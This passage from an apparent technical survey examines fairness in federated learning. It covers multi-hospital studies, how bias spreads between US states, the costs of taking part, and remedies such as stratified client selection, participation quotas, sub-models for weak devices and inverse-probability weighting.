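In the kidney-injury study, small hospitals gained the most from working with others. Cao and colleagues also tested a federated method in which a second model learns how to combine the hospitals' predictions. Its AUC for any injury was 0.826, compared with 0.770 for hospitals using their own models, and only one hospital's own model did better. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own models, but the federated model reached an AUC above 0.80 at three of them.

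A 2025 study of spine X-rays, *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, also found that hospitals with less data gained more from federated learning. At two hospitals with few images, models trained only on local data misjudged one angle of the lower spine by 11.1 and 16.5 degrees on average, and FedAvg cut these errors to 5.4 and 6.9 degrees. At two hospitals with many images, FedAvg reduced the error by less than two degrees.

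*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines location as well as size. It uses data on 22,234 people with HIV at six clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras (two clinics) and Mexico. Haiti has 61% of the patients, so weighting by size favours the poorest of the five countries.

Federated training barely improved on Haiti's own model, while the clinics in Mexico and Honduras gained much more. For predicting death within a year, the overall AUC was 0.747 with separate models, 0.757 with FedAvg and 0.762 with pooled data. The gains in Honduras are uncertain because its clinics recorded only 11 and 13 deaths. The team repeated the experiment over 250 random splits of the data, but this cannot make up for so few deaths.

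To separate size from location, Jackson and colleagues shuffled all the patients into six artificial clinics of the original sizes. Small clinics still gained more, but the gains differed from those at the real clinics. The two clinics in Honduras, for example, are similar in size, yet one gained far more than the other. The team then divided Brazil's patients into artificial sites that they made progressively less alike. FedAvg became less accurate as the differences grew, and when the differences were very large, each site did better with its own model.

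### How bias spreads between US states

A small site can gain accuracy from a shared model and still end up with a wider gap between groups of people. Chang and Shokri (2023) tested this with US census data in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*. They treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, gave each one 1,000 training examples, and included all of them in every round, so differences in dataset size or participation cannot explain their results.

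Their main measure is the equalised odds gap. Write $A$ for a person's group, $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat Y$ for the prediction. The gap is

$$\Delta = \max_{a,\,a',\,y}\left|P(\hat Y = + \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat Y = + \mid A=a', Y=y)\right|.$$

Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60% of high-income men and 45% of high-income women. The gap is 0.15, unless the rates of high-income predictions for men and women differ by more among people with low incomes. For each of three training methods, the researchers measured this gap within each state and averaged it across the states.

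| Prediction and grouping | Each state alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income above $50,000, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

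FedAvg was more accurate than separate training on all three tasks. On income, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between men and women by about a third. On insurance and employment, it narrowed every gap about as much as pooling the data did. The mix of groups varied more between states in the income data than in the other two datasets, which may be why the gap widened only on income.

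Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm itself adds bias, because FedAvg and pooled training used the same data. The income results support this only weakly. More than half of the increase in the gap between men and women also appeared with pooling. The remaining difference between pooling and FedAvg (0.021) is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled result over five runs (0.030). The gaps by race are also hard to measure, because each state's 2,000 test examples were split among nine racial groups, some of them very small.

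States whose own models had wide gaps received a fairer model from FedAvg, while states whose own models had narrow gaps received a less fair one. Part of this pattern is automatic, because when every state receives the same model, the states that started with the narrowest gaps are the most likely to end up with wider ones.

The better evidence that bias spreads comes from a test of each state's influence on the others. In every round, the researchers recalculated the average without state $i$'s update and measured how the gap in state $j$ changed:

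$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t}\left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right].$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the same model without state $i$'s update, and $D_j$ is state $j$'s data. If the gap in state $j$ is 0.20 with the update and 0.19 without it, that round adds −0.01 to the sum, because state $i$ made the model less fair for state $j$. States with wide gaps tended to have a negative influence on others, and states with narrow gaps a positive one. The sum counts only immediate effects, so it does not show how the final model would differ if a biased state had never joined.

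The researchers traced the effect to the 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters that act directly on the input for sex. Training in the most biased state enlarged these parameters, and averaging spread the increase to every client's model. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many real models do not take sex as an input, so their bias would be harder to locate.

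Chang and Shokri also ran tests on skin images from four medical centres. At all four, FedAvg widened the accuracy gap between men and women and produced a less accurate model than the centre's own. Training had largely failed, so the result is weak evidence about federations where training succeeds.

### More diverse data or one site's bias

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) argues that federated learning can promote fairness between groups because it draws on demographically diverse data that institutions cannot pool. This is plausible when the alternative is a hospital training alone, and the gains at small hospitals support it. But federation adds no diversity over pooling the same records, and the Jacksonville results show that it can make worse use of them.

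More institutions do not guarantee more diversity. In the kidney-injury study, 98% of training cases came from academic hospitals and 79% of patients were non-Hispanic white. Neither that study nor the HIV study reports accuracy by race or income, so the gains at small sites are stronger evidence of benefits to those sites than to particular racial or income groups.

Federation is most likely to help an under-represented group when the sites serving it have too little data to train a good model alone and their patients' outcomes follow much the same patterns as elsewhere. The risk is greater when a site already has enough data for a good model of its own but differs from the sites that dominate the average. Jacksonville fits this description for long stays in intensive care. A dominant site does not always harm the others, however. The small HIV clinics gained even though Haiti supplied most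 of the data and has a very different epidemic.

All clients in the census study were the same size, so it cannot show how a site's size affects how far its bias spreads. Under FedAvg, bias from a site with half the data should spread further than bias from one state among 51, but none of these hospital studies measured this.

Sites can adapt the shared model to their own data. Jackson and colleagues trained it a little further on each clinic's patients, which improved predictions of death for both FedAvg and FedProx. Ren and colleagues suggest doing this instead of equalising the hospitals' dataset sizes.

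### The cost of joining

An institution gets none of these benefits if it lacks the resources to take part. In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) draw on three years of building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Every site needed staff who could run the training software and fix its faults, and configuring firewalls alone took weeks. They say that most of the budget needs to go on coordination, governance and helping different professions understand one another, though they give no figures. They also warn that members' computing hardware may range from a single graphics processor to large clusters, and that without deliberate intervention federated networks will concentrate power in institutions that already have it.

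These were institutions in rich countries. The 2025 review *Federated Learning in Public Health* lists unreliable internet access, outdated computers and a lack of skilled staff as barriers in poorer countries. Some hospitals keep their records on paper, and *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* (2026) notes that they would have to digitise these before they could train a model.

The hospital studies probably understate these obstacles, because they simulated federation with records that research networks or hospital groups had already collected and standardised. Even so, Cao and colleagues excluded hospitals with fewer than 20 eligible operations a year, which might have gained the most. In the HIV network, the clinics in Haiti and Honduras treat 64% of the patients but did not routinely record cancer diagnoses, so the model that predicts cancer learned nothing from them.

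## Remedies that change who takes part

When a model works badly for some people because their devices contribute too little, a developer can try to get those devices to contribute more. The server can choose clients differently, or give weak and slow devices a task they can finish.

### Reserving places for each group

In stratified sampling, the server sorts clients into groups called strata and draws a set number at random from each. In the two-group example from the theory section, group B is 40% of the population but supplies only 21% of the updates. If the server reserves four of every ten places for B, B supplies 40% of them and the optimum returns to 4, as long as enough B clients are available and they resemble the rest of B.

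The server can also draw in other proportions and correct for them when it averages. *FedSTaS* (2024) describes an earlier method, FedSTS, which averages the updates within each stratum and then weights the strata by size:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} N_h\,\bar w_h .$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of clients in stratum $h$ and $\bar w_h$ is the average update from those drawn. If the server draws five clients from each group, B's average still gets 40% of the weight. But $N_h$ has to be based on the target population. Of every 1,000 people in the example, 600 A clients and 200 B clients enrol, so a server that counts enrolled clients gives B 25% of the weight.

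Unequal draws make sense when clients in one stratum vary more than those in another. The algorithm in *Variance-Reduced Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Stratified Client Selection* (2022) takes each stratum's size and standard deviation as inputs. Suppose B's standard deviation is three times A's. The usual rule in survey statistics multiplies size by standard deviation, which gives 600 for A and 1,200 for B, so the server would draw two B clients for every A client.

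The server also needs each client's stratum. A phone can report its device model, which is enough to balance device tiers, as Zanella and colleagues did in their simulation. FedSTS groups clients whose gradients are similar, and *Stratify* (2025) selects clients by the labels in their data, such as kinds of object, using encryption to keep each client's label counts private. These strata may be closer to what matters for the trained model, but the server can form them only from clients that have already responded. Within each stratum, FedSTS is also more likely to select clients with large gradients, and the formula above does not correct for this preference.

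### Quotas over many rounds

A quota guarantees each client a minimum share of rounds over the long run. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, wanted to keep rounds short without always picking the fastest clients. They required every client's long-run selection rate to be at least $\beta$, and enforced this with a virtual queue, a running count of what the server owes each client:

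$$Z_{t+1,n} = \max(Z_{t,n} + \beta - x_{t,n},\ 0).$$

The term $x_{t,n}$ is 1 if the server selects client $n$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.2$, a client's queue grows by 0.2 each round the server passes it over and reaches 1.0 after five rounds. If the server selects the client in the sixth round, the queue drops to 0.2. If a client trains only once every ten rounds, its queue gains 2 and loses 1 over those rounds, so it keeps growing. In each round, the server weighs the clients' queues against how long they are likely to take, estimated from their past performance. The server can therefore pass over a slow client for a while, but it eventually selects it.

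Later methods adapt this approach. *FairEnergy* (2025) replaces the queue with a moving average of recent participation and sets a minimum for it. *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) makes the queue grow faster for clients with better reputations, which could disadvantage weak devices if being slow gives them poor reputations. *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) combines a similar quota with a selection method that tries to choose clients whose combined update resembles the one all clients would produce together.

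A quota cannot make clients take part more often than they are able to. *Federated Learning Under Intermittent Client Availability and Time-Varying Communication Constraints* (2022) notes that a desired participation rate may be unachievable, and that the server does not know in advance which rates are achievable. In the Peking University logs, 213 of 1,000 phones were available less than 5% of the time, so no selection rule could have them train in one round out of ten.

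Quotas for individual phones also suit small federations better than large ones. When Google trained its Japanese keyboard model, each available phone could take part in only about half a round on average, so a queue that guarantees a participation rate over hundreds of rounds would not have had time to take effect. A quota for each phone model or region would be more practical.

### Cumulative Utility Parity

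Counting turns ignores whether a client gained anything from them. In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, published in February 2026, Behfar and Mortier propose to track each client's benefit over the whole of training. A client's utility in a round is the improvement in the model on its own data, usually the fall in loss. They add this up over the rounds in which the client took part and divide by its availability $\pi_k$, the share of rounds in which it could have done so:

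$$U_k = \frac{g_{k,1} + g_{k,2} + \dots + g_{k,T}}{\pi_k}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $g_{k,t}$ is client $k$'s gain in round $t$, or zero if it did not train. Parity means $U_k$ is about the same for every client.

Behfar and Mortier divide each phone's total gain by its availability to separate physical limits from bias that the server could avoid. Suppose one phone is available 80% of the time and gains 0.8 in total, while another is available 20% of the time and gains 0.2. Both have an adjusted utility of 1, so the outcome counts as fair even though one phone gained four times as much. But if the second phone is rarely available because its owner has no wi-fi at home, this measure counts that disadvantage as a physical limit.

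The method works as follows.

1. The server notes which clients are available and updates its estimate of each client's availability.
2. It gives each available client a score of $(1 + \lambda\, m_k)/(\pi_k + \epsilon)$, where $m_k$ is the number of rounds the client has missed, $\lambda$ sets how much those count, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.
3. The clients with the highest scores train, and the server combines their updates.
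4. The server adds each client's gain to its running total.

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the value used in one of the experiments, a phone available for 10 of 20 rounds scores about 16, and one available for only 2 scores about 136. The less available phone is therefore selected almost every time it is available.

The theory behind the method targets both equal turns for all clients and smaller differences in adjusted utility, and these can conflict. In the example of the two phones, equal turns with equal gains would make the rarer phone's adjusted utility four times as high as the other's. The proof that the method reduces these differences assumes that every client has the same chance of selection whenever it is available. Drawing at random from the available clients already comes close to that, so the proof gives little reason to expect selection by score to do better than a random draw.

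Behfar and Mortier tested the method for 50 rounds on a public image dataset, with 100 simulated clients that followed the Peking University logs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Jain's index of accuracy | Relative spread of adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-FFL, which gives clients with high loss more weight | 60.1% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PHP-FL, which corrects for participation rates | 67.7% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
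| New method | 80.4% | 0.975 | 0.28 |
| New method with surrogates | 80.4% | 0.975 | 0.19 |

The gains in accuracy and evenness are large, but this comparison leaves out random selection. The last two rows differ only in how each client's gains are counted. A surrogate uses an absent client's last known model to estimate what that client would have gained, then adds a discounted amount to its total. This does not change the shared model, so the spread falls from 0.28 to 0.19 while every client's accuracy stays the same. The clients differ by image class, not by any attribute of their owners, so the test does not measure fairness across income or age groups.

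### Unequal selection that helped the worst-off

Equal participation and equal performance are different goals, and a September 2026 experiment separates them clearly. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning*, choose clients whose updates differ from one another, so that a round does not fill up with near-duplicates. The server scales each client's update to length 1 and computes the similarity of every pair, which gives a matrix $C$. It then looks for the set $S$ of clients that maximises

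$$(1-\theta)\log\det C_S + \theta \sum_{n \in S} q_n ,$$

where $C_S$ is the part of the matrix for those clients and $q_n$ is a quality score, such as the model's current loss on client $n$. The determinant measures how varied the set is. For two clients with similarity $c$, it is $1 - c^2$, so it is 1 for unrelated updates, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for identical ones. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the server adds clients one at a time, choosing the one that raises the total most.

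The test used pictures of clothing and 30 simulated clients, split into ten artificial groups of three. Clients in the same group had the same mix of data. The server selected 18 clients in each of 20,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues used total variation to measure how unevenly the server selected the groups. This is the fraction of selections that would have to move to another group to make all ten shares equal.

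| Selection rule | Total variation | Accuracy for the worst-off client |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.0019 | Lowest of the four |
| New method | 0.1364 | Highest |
| Highest loss first | 0.1934 | Better than uniform |
| Largest gradient first | 0.2241 | Better than uniform |

Uniform selection distributed places almost equally, but the worst-off client fared worse under it than under any other rule, including the most skewed. The new method gave some groups about 6% of the places and others as much as 16%.

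The two-group example shows why this can happen. The groups' losses are equal only if the model settles at 5, which would require B to supply half of the updates although it is 40% of the population. A developer who audits participation alone would report that as a bias against A.

However, skewed selection can also hurt some clients. With $\theta$ at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the new method performed worse for the worst-off client than uniform selection did. A version that picked a varied set of clients once, before training, and kept it throughout performed very badly for the clients left out.

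The method would also be hard to run on phones. Every 20 rounds, all clients have to send updates for the server to compare. With 30 clients, this adds 3.3% to their total work. With the phone counts from Google's Japanese keyboard model, it would multiply the work by more than 270, and the phones hardest to reach would still be missing from the comparison. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would rule out the comparison.

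### What fair selection costs

In *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025) asked how much accuracy and time are lost when clients participate evenly. They simulated 50 clients and selected 20 in each of 50 rounds. Two of their selection rules balance a client's speed against its past selections. RBFF divides the client's speed score by one plus its number of past selections. A client with a score of 200 and nine past selections (200/10 = 20) therefore ranks below one with a score of 50 and one past selection (50/2 = 25). RBCSF subtracts a penalty for each past selection.

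Each client kept the same speed throughout in the static setting and drew a new speed every round in the volatile setting. The table shows results for handwritten characters when each client held only two classes. Time is in thousands of seconds, and evenness of selection is Jain's index computed on how often the server chose each client.

| Rule | Static: accuracy | Time | Evenness | Volatile: accuracy | Time | Evenness |
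|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6% | 25.5 | 0.973 | 38.2% | 26.3 | 0.969 |
| RBFF | 35.0% | 24.0 | 0.873 | 38.6% | 22.9 | 0.994 |
| RBCSF | 29.9% | 26.6 | 0.726 | 37.9% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Fastest processor | 29.7% | 17.5 | 0.400 | 36.3% | 19.2 | 0.973 |
| Fastest connection | 28.6% | 21.0 | 0.400 | 36.9% | 23.0 | 0.964 |

RBFF took 37% longer than picking the fastest processors in the static setting and 19% longer in the volatile one, but it was quicker than random selection in both.

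The accuracy figures are much less informative. Random selection ignores speed, so it should reach about the same accuracy whether speeds vary or not, yet it scored 31.6% in one setting and 38.2% in the other. That gap is larger than almost any difference between the rules. The order of the rules also changes on the other two datasets, clothing and everyday objects. Zaland and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Their results don't contradict this, but the experiment is too noisy to measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by making selection fairer.

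The volatile setting also removes the problem that fair selection is meant to solve. Each client's speed is redrawn from the same range every round, so no client stays slow, and even a server that always picks the fastest clients chooses all of them about equally often. The static setting is closer to the situation of a cheap phone, which is slow every night. In that setting, the server picked the same 20 clients every time and never trained on the other 30.

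### Letting slow phones finish less, or finish late

Choosing a slow phone more often achieves little if its update arrives after the round has closed. One remedy is to let each client train for a fixed time and return whatever update it has by then. Hard and colleagues tested this in simulations where slow clients held data that no other clients had. They set the time limit so that 75% of clients could finish one pass through their data.

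FARe-DUST, one of two methods designed to use late updates, keeps the speed of over-selection and uses a "teacher" model to pass on information from slow clients.

1. The server closes each round once the fastest clients have reported, and updates the shared model.
2. It keeps the total of each round's updates on file for a number of later rounds (50 in the tests below) and adds late reports to the total for the round in which they started.
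3. For each newly selected client, it picks one of the stored totals at random and applies it to the current model. The result is the teacher.
4. The client downloads both models. It trains the current one on its own examples, with a penalty for making predictions that differ from the teacher's.

A fast client can learn this way about things that are missing from its own data. For example, if it has a handwritten letter O and the teacher model assigns a fairly high probability to the digit 0, the client's model learns something about zeros without ever seeing a labelled one.

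FeAST-on-MSG keeps a second model alongside the shared one and uses the second as its final model. When late updates for a round arrive, the server combines them with those that came on time, applies the total to the second model, and averages in a corrected version of the shared model from that round. In the tests, the server waited up to 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, for late updates.

In the handwriting test, only slow clients held the digits 0 to 4, and in the photograph test, only slow clients held vehicles. FARe-DUST builds on FedAdam, which is FedAvg with the Adam optimiser on the server.

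| Method | Digits 0 to 4 | All characters | Handwriting time (1,000 s) | Vehicles | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, over-selection | 53.2% | 79.0% | 269 | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| FedAvg, time limit | 57.8% | 77.9% | 172 | 18.3% | 37.3% |
| FedAvg, waiting for everyone | 70.8% | 83.2% | 780 | 47.9% | 40.4% |
| FedAdam, over-selection | 55.8% | 80.2% | 267 | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| FedAdam, waiting for everyone | 79.8% | 85.4% | 772 | 52.2% | 44.2% |
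| FARe-DUST | 91.7% | 87.0% | 268 | 51.9% | 44.7% |
| FeAST-on-MSG | 99.2% | 65.2% | 185 | 58.6% | 31.9% |

FARe-DUST raised accuracy on the slow clients' digits by 36 points over FedAdam with over-selection, in the same time, and also improved overall accuracy. FeAST-on-MSG did even better on those digits but lost accuracy on the other characters. Hard and colleagues attribute this trade-off to tuning, since they chose its settings to maximise accuracy on slow clients' data. They tuned FARe-DUST for the same goal but gave FedAvg and FedAdam standard settings from earlier work, so the comparison somewhat favours the new methods.

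When slow clients differed mainly in how much data they had, FARe-DUST brought no such benefit. It scored 77.5% on the same digits, while FedAdam with over-selection scored 81.3%.

FARe-DUST needs only the arrival time of each phone's update, not information about the owner or the phone model. But every client must download two models instead of one. Hard and colleagues estimate that this adds only a few percent to the total delay, though it would matter more for a large model on a slow connection.

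### Smaller models for phones with little memory

A phone that cannot hold the whole model can train part of it, called a sub-model. HeteroFL, a method from 2020, sends weak devices a slice of each layer, and the server averages each parameter over the clients that trained it. FedHM, from 2021, replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two smaller ones. Replacing a table of 10,000 rows and 32 columns with tables of 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 32, for example, reduces the number of entries from 320,000 to about 80,000.

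Both methods reach a limit when only one column is left. Desai, Meisburger and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Collaborative Filtering Using FAIR*, removed that limit for recommenders, whose tables can take up gigabytes. FAIR makes several parameters share one stored number. Suppose the full model has the parameters 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a phone has room for two numbers. The server pairs the first parameter with the third and the second with the fourth, and sends the averages, 4 and 6. If the phone's training changes these to 5 and 6, the server expands them to 5, 6, 5, 6 and averages the result with the other clients' models. This lets the phone contribute, but its update also pulls parameters that should differ toward the same value.

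The pairing has to be consistent across phones. When Desai and colleagues let each device use an unrelated pairing, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98% to 88% with models a quarter of the full size.

One study compared FAIR with leaving weak devices out, using data from the 100 most active users of a book site and of Amazon. Under FAIR, devices that could not hold the full model trained one half its size. The study scored recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the right items near the top.

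| Users who can hold the full model | Books: others left out | Books: FAIR | Amazon: others left out | Amazon: FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| 20% | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.006 | 0.109 |
| 30% | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

FAIR helped most when few devices could hold the full model. On the book data, 20% of users were nearly enough to train a good model for all users, so including the rest added little. On the Amazon data, FAIR was always better than exclusion but well short of the 0.178 that FedAvg reached when every device trained the full model. When half the Amazon users had models a sixteenth of the full size, FAIR scored only 0.056, slightly less than if everyone had trained the small model.

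FAIR saves memory but not computation. A phone short of both could start training but might still miss the deadline.

### Taking part through a reduced task

With lighter tasks, a group may take part in every round and still be served worse, because the model learns less from that group. The time limit in Hard and colleagues' photograph test is an example. It let slow clients report on time, so it would have looked better than over-selection if judged by participation alone. But accuracy on vehicles was 18.3%, less than half the accuracy under over-selection, which discarded late updates. Slow clients completed only part of a pass through their data before the time limit, while fast clients completed more than one. Under over-selection, few slow clients were included in a round, but those that were had trained in full.

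Training sub-models on weaker devices carries the same risk. In Maeng and colleagues' simulation, using sub-models with fewer channels was nearly as unfair as excluding low-tier devices when device tier was strongly linked to users' tastes. Desai and colleagues could not have detected this, because they assigned memory to users without regard to their tastes and scored the server's full model on all users together.

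Running a model takes less memory than training it, so some phones that can train only a sub-model could still run the full one, and their owners would benefit from what other phones contributed. Whether that makes up for the weaker training signal depends on how far their data differ from everyone else's. A developer could find out only by comparing accuracy for owners of weak phones when those phones are excluded, when they train with the reduced task, and when a server that simulates them does the full training.

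### Tests on real devices, and people outside the system

None of the experiments with these methods trained a model on people's phones. The table shows how much of each test came from real devices and who counted as disadvantaged.

| Remedy | Taken from real devices | Clients at a disadvantage in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative Utility Parity | Logs of when phones were available | Simulated clients with low availability |
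| Determinantal scheduling | Nothing | The worst-off of 30 clients in artificial groups |
| RBFF and RBCSF | Nothing | Clients that the server selected less often |
| FAIR | Nothing | Users to whom the researchers assigned little memory |
| FARe-DUST and FeAST-on-MSG | Delays modelled on production systems | Clients to whom the researchers assigned particular digits, objects or topics |

Hard and colleagues note that their simulated server selected clients uniformly, whereas real slow phones probably report for training less often. The remedies that have run on millions of phones are Meta's asynchronous training and Google's encrypted uploads. Neither company has published results by income, age or device tier.

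Selection rules can only choose among enrolled clients, and better testing would not remove this limit. For example, a virtual queue starts when a client registers, and Cumulative Utility Parity divides by a client's availability, which has to be above zero. Lighter tasks can widen enrolment a little, because a smaller model may let an operator lower its memory requirement and enrol phones it used to turn away. But lighter tasks do not bring in people who have no wi-fi, decline to take part or own no phone. A server can reserve extra places for enrolled members of an under-represented group to stand in for missing members. This works only if the enrolled and missing members have similar data, which the server cannot tell from the enrolled phones' updates.

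## Remedies that reweight the updates

A server can also accept whichever updates arrive and change how much each one counts. There are two main ways to choose the weights. Inclusion weights give more influence to clients that were less likely to contribute, to restore the mix of people in the target population. Loss weights give more influence to clients whose data the current model fits badly, to help the people it serves worst. Because these goals differ, the two methods produce different models even when both work perfectly.

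### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Post-stratification is the simplest way to set inclusion weights. After a round, the server sorts the updates by group and multiplies each update by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the updates. In the two-group example from the theory section, B is 40% of the population but supplies 21% of the updates, so each B update gets a weight of 0.40/0.21, or 1.9. Each A update gets 0.60/0.79, or 0.76. B then has 40% of the total weight, which moves the optimum from 2.1 back to 4. Unlike stratified sampling, post-stratification doesn't require the server to find extra B clients before the round starts.

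Inverse-probability weighting works client by client and can take many traits into account. The idea dates back at least to Horvitz and Thompson's work on survey sampling in 1952. If client $i$ has a probability $p_{i,r}$ of inclusion in round $r$ and sends the update $\Delta_{i,r}$, the server computes

$$\hat\Delta_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S_r} \frac{\Delta_{i,r}}{p_{i,r}},$$

where $S_r$ is the set of clients whose updates arrived and $N$ is the size of the target population. A client with a probability of 0.2 appears in one round out of five and counts five times when it does. Averaged over many rounds, it counts once per round, like everyone else.

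The table applies this to 1,000 people from the example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the target population | 600 | 400 |
| Enrolled clients | 600 | 200 |
| Updates in an average round | 300 | 80 |
| Weight per update, correcting participation only | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total weight, correcting participation only | 600 | 200 |
| Weight per update, full correction | 2 | 5 |
| Total weight, full correction | 600 | 400 |

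Full correction gives B 40% of the weight and restores the optimum of 4. Correcting participation alone gives B 25%, which leaves the optimum at 2.5.

Inverse-probability weighting relies on two assumptions. One is that the server has measured every trait that affects both a client's chance of inclusion and its data. Suppose half of B's clients have a best value of 8 and the other half 12, and that 80% of the first half enrol but only 20% of the second. B's overall enrolment rate is still 50%. A server that records only membership of B would give every B update a weight of 5, but the enrolled B clients have an average best value of 8.8 instead of 10. The optimum would be about 3.5, even though B's total weight was correct.

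The other assumption is that everyone in the target population has a nonzero probability of inclusion. If someone's probability is zero, the server cannot divide by it to compute a weight, and it has no update from that person to weight. It can only give extra weight to enrolled people who seem similar to the missing ones.

### Very small probabilities

A client with a tiny chance of inclusion gets an enormous weight when it does appear, so the average depends heavily on which such clients happened to turn up. The measure of precision from the hospital example applies here too. For updates with weights $w_i$, it is

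$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the two-group example, the 380 updates with weights of 2 and 5 are equivalent to about 310 equally weighted ones, a modest loss.

If B's inclusion probability were 0.005 instead of 0.2, only two B clients would contribute in an average round, each with a weight of 200, and the 302 updates would be equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. In 13% of rounds, no B client would contribute. The weights would still be correct on average, but the model would move sharply towards B when a B client appeared and towards A when none did.

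Morishita's convergence bound shows the same problem. Two of the three parts of its noise term are proportional to $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on every client's inclusion probability. Very small probabilities can also force the server to train in smaller steps. Unlike the bias floor, the noise fades over enough rounds, but training may end before then.

A server can cap the weights, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. With a cap of 50, the two B updates would have a total weight of 100 against 600 for A, and the optimum would be 1.4.

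### Opt-outs that depend on the data

When people refuse to take part because of what is in their data or because the model works badly for them, sign-up details such as age and phone model cannot fully explain who is missing. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that tries to correct for both these refusals and stragglers.

The method assumes that a person's data affect their willingness to take part only through their satisfaction with the system. The server asks users how satisfied they are and uses their answers and sign-up details to estimate each user's probability of responding. It then draws clients from those who responded, with chances inversely proportional to that probability. Clients from groups that rarely respond are therefore chosen more often when they do respond, which has the same average effect as scaling up their updates.

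The difficulty is that people who do not respond may not rate their satisfaction either. Goetze and colleagues use a shadow variable, a known trait that is related to satisfaction but has no further effect on whether someone responds. Write $R$ for 1 if a user responds and 0 otherwise, $S$ for satisfaction, $Z$ for the shadow variable and $D'$ for the other sign-up details. The server looks for response probabilities $\pi(D', S)$ that satisfy

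$$E\left[\left(\frac{R}{\pi(D',S)} - 1\right) f(D',Z)\right] = 0$$

for several functions $f$ of the known traits. In other words, the weighted responders must reproduce the known traits of all users.

Suppose that 100 users have fast processors and 100 have slow ones. Among those who respond, 64 fast-processor users are satisfied and 8 are dissatisfied, while 32 slow-processor users are satisfied and 24 are dissatisfied. If satisfied users respond with probability $a$ and dissatisfied users with probability $b$, the weighted counts have to add up to 100 in each group:

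$$\frac{64}{a} + \frac{8}{b} = 100, \qquad \frac{32}{a} + \frac{24}{b} = 100.$$

The solution is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, so each dissatisfied responder should count twice as much as a satisfied one. The server computed this without knowing how satisfied the users who did not respond were.

Goetze and colleagues suggest processing power as a possible shadow variable. It might work for opt-outs, but it is a poor choice for stragglers because a slow processor is one of the main reasons a phone misses the deadline. The assumption about satisfaction can fail too. Someone who likes a keyboard but types about a medical condition may opt out for privacy, and a satisfaction rating would not reflect that concern.

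Goetze and colleagues tested FLOSS in a preliminary simulation with one task with two possible answers. Missing data reduced accuracy, and adding clients did not help unless the server corrected for who was missing. As the number of clients grew, FLOSS came close to the accuracy of training with no missing data. The results cover only average accuracy, so they do not show whether any group's accuracy improved. Goetze and colleagues say that correcting for missing data can improve fairness in some cases.

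### Known population totals

FLOSS uses one model for all the reasons a client might not respond. Morishita objects that enrolment and participation happen at different times and for different reasons. A single model might fit a chance correlation between a phone's recent connection record and its owner's decision months earlier not to enrol.

In Morishita's method, FedIPW, the server estimates the probability of enrolment before training by comparing people who enrolled with people who did not. In each round, it estimates the probability that an enrolled client participates, then divides each update by the product of the two estimates.

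The enrolment step needs individual records of people who never enrolled. A keyboard company could have these for users whose phones have too little memory to train the model, but not for people who use a different keyboard or own no phone.

If individual records are missing, FedIPW can use population totals instead, a technique called calibration. The server gives each enrolled client a weight $q_i$ such that

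$$\sum_i q_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i q_i\, b(Z_i) = \mu_b,$$

where $b(Z_i)$ lists client $i$'s relevant traits and $\mu_b$ is their known average in the target population. In the example, a census that puts B at 40% of the population would lead the server to give each enrolled B client twice the weight of an A client. It would then correct for participation in the usual way and reach the optimum of 4. Post-stratification on enrolled clients is a special case in which the traits are simply group memberships.

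Calibration can match several totals without data on how they combine. But if half the population has old phones and half lives in rural areas, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 50%, so the server could match both totals and still greatly underrepresent rural people with old phones. Calibration also cannot match a total for a region where nobody enrolled. Morishita proves that calibration removes the bias if the chosen totals capture everything about enrolment that affects the average update, but expects this to be rare in practice.

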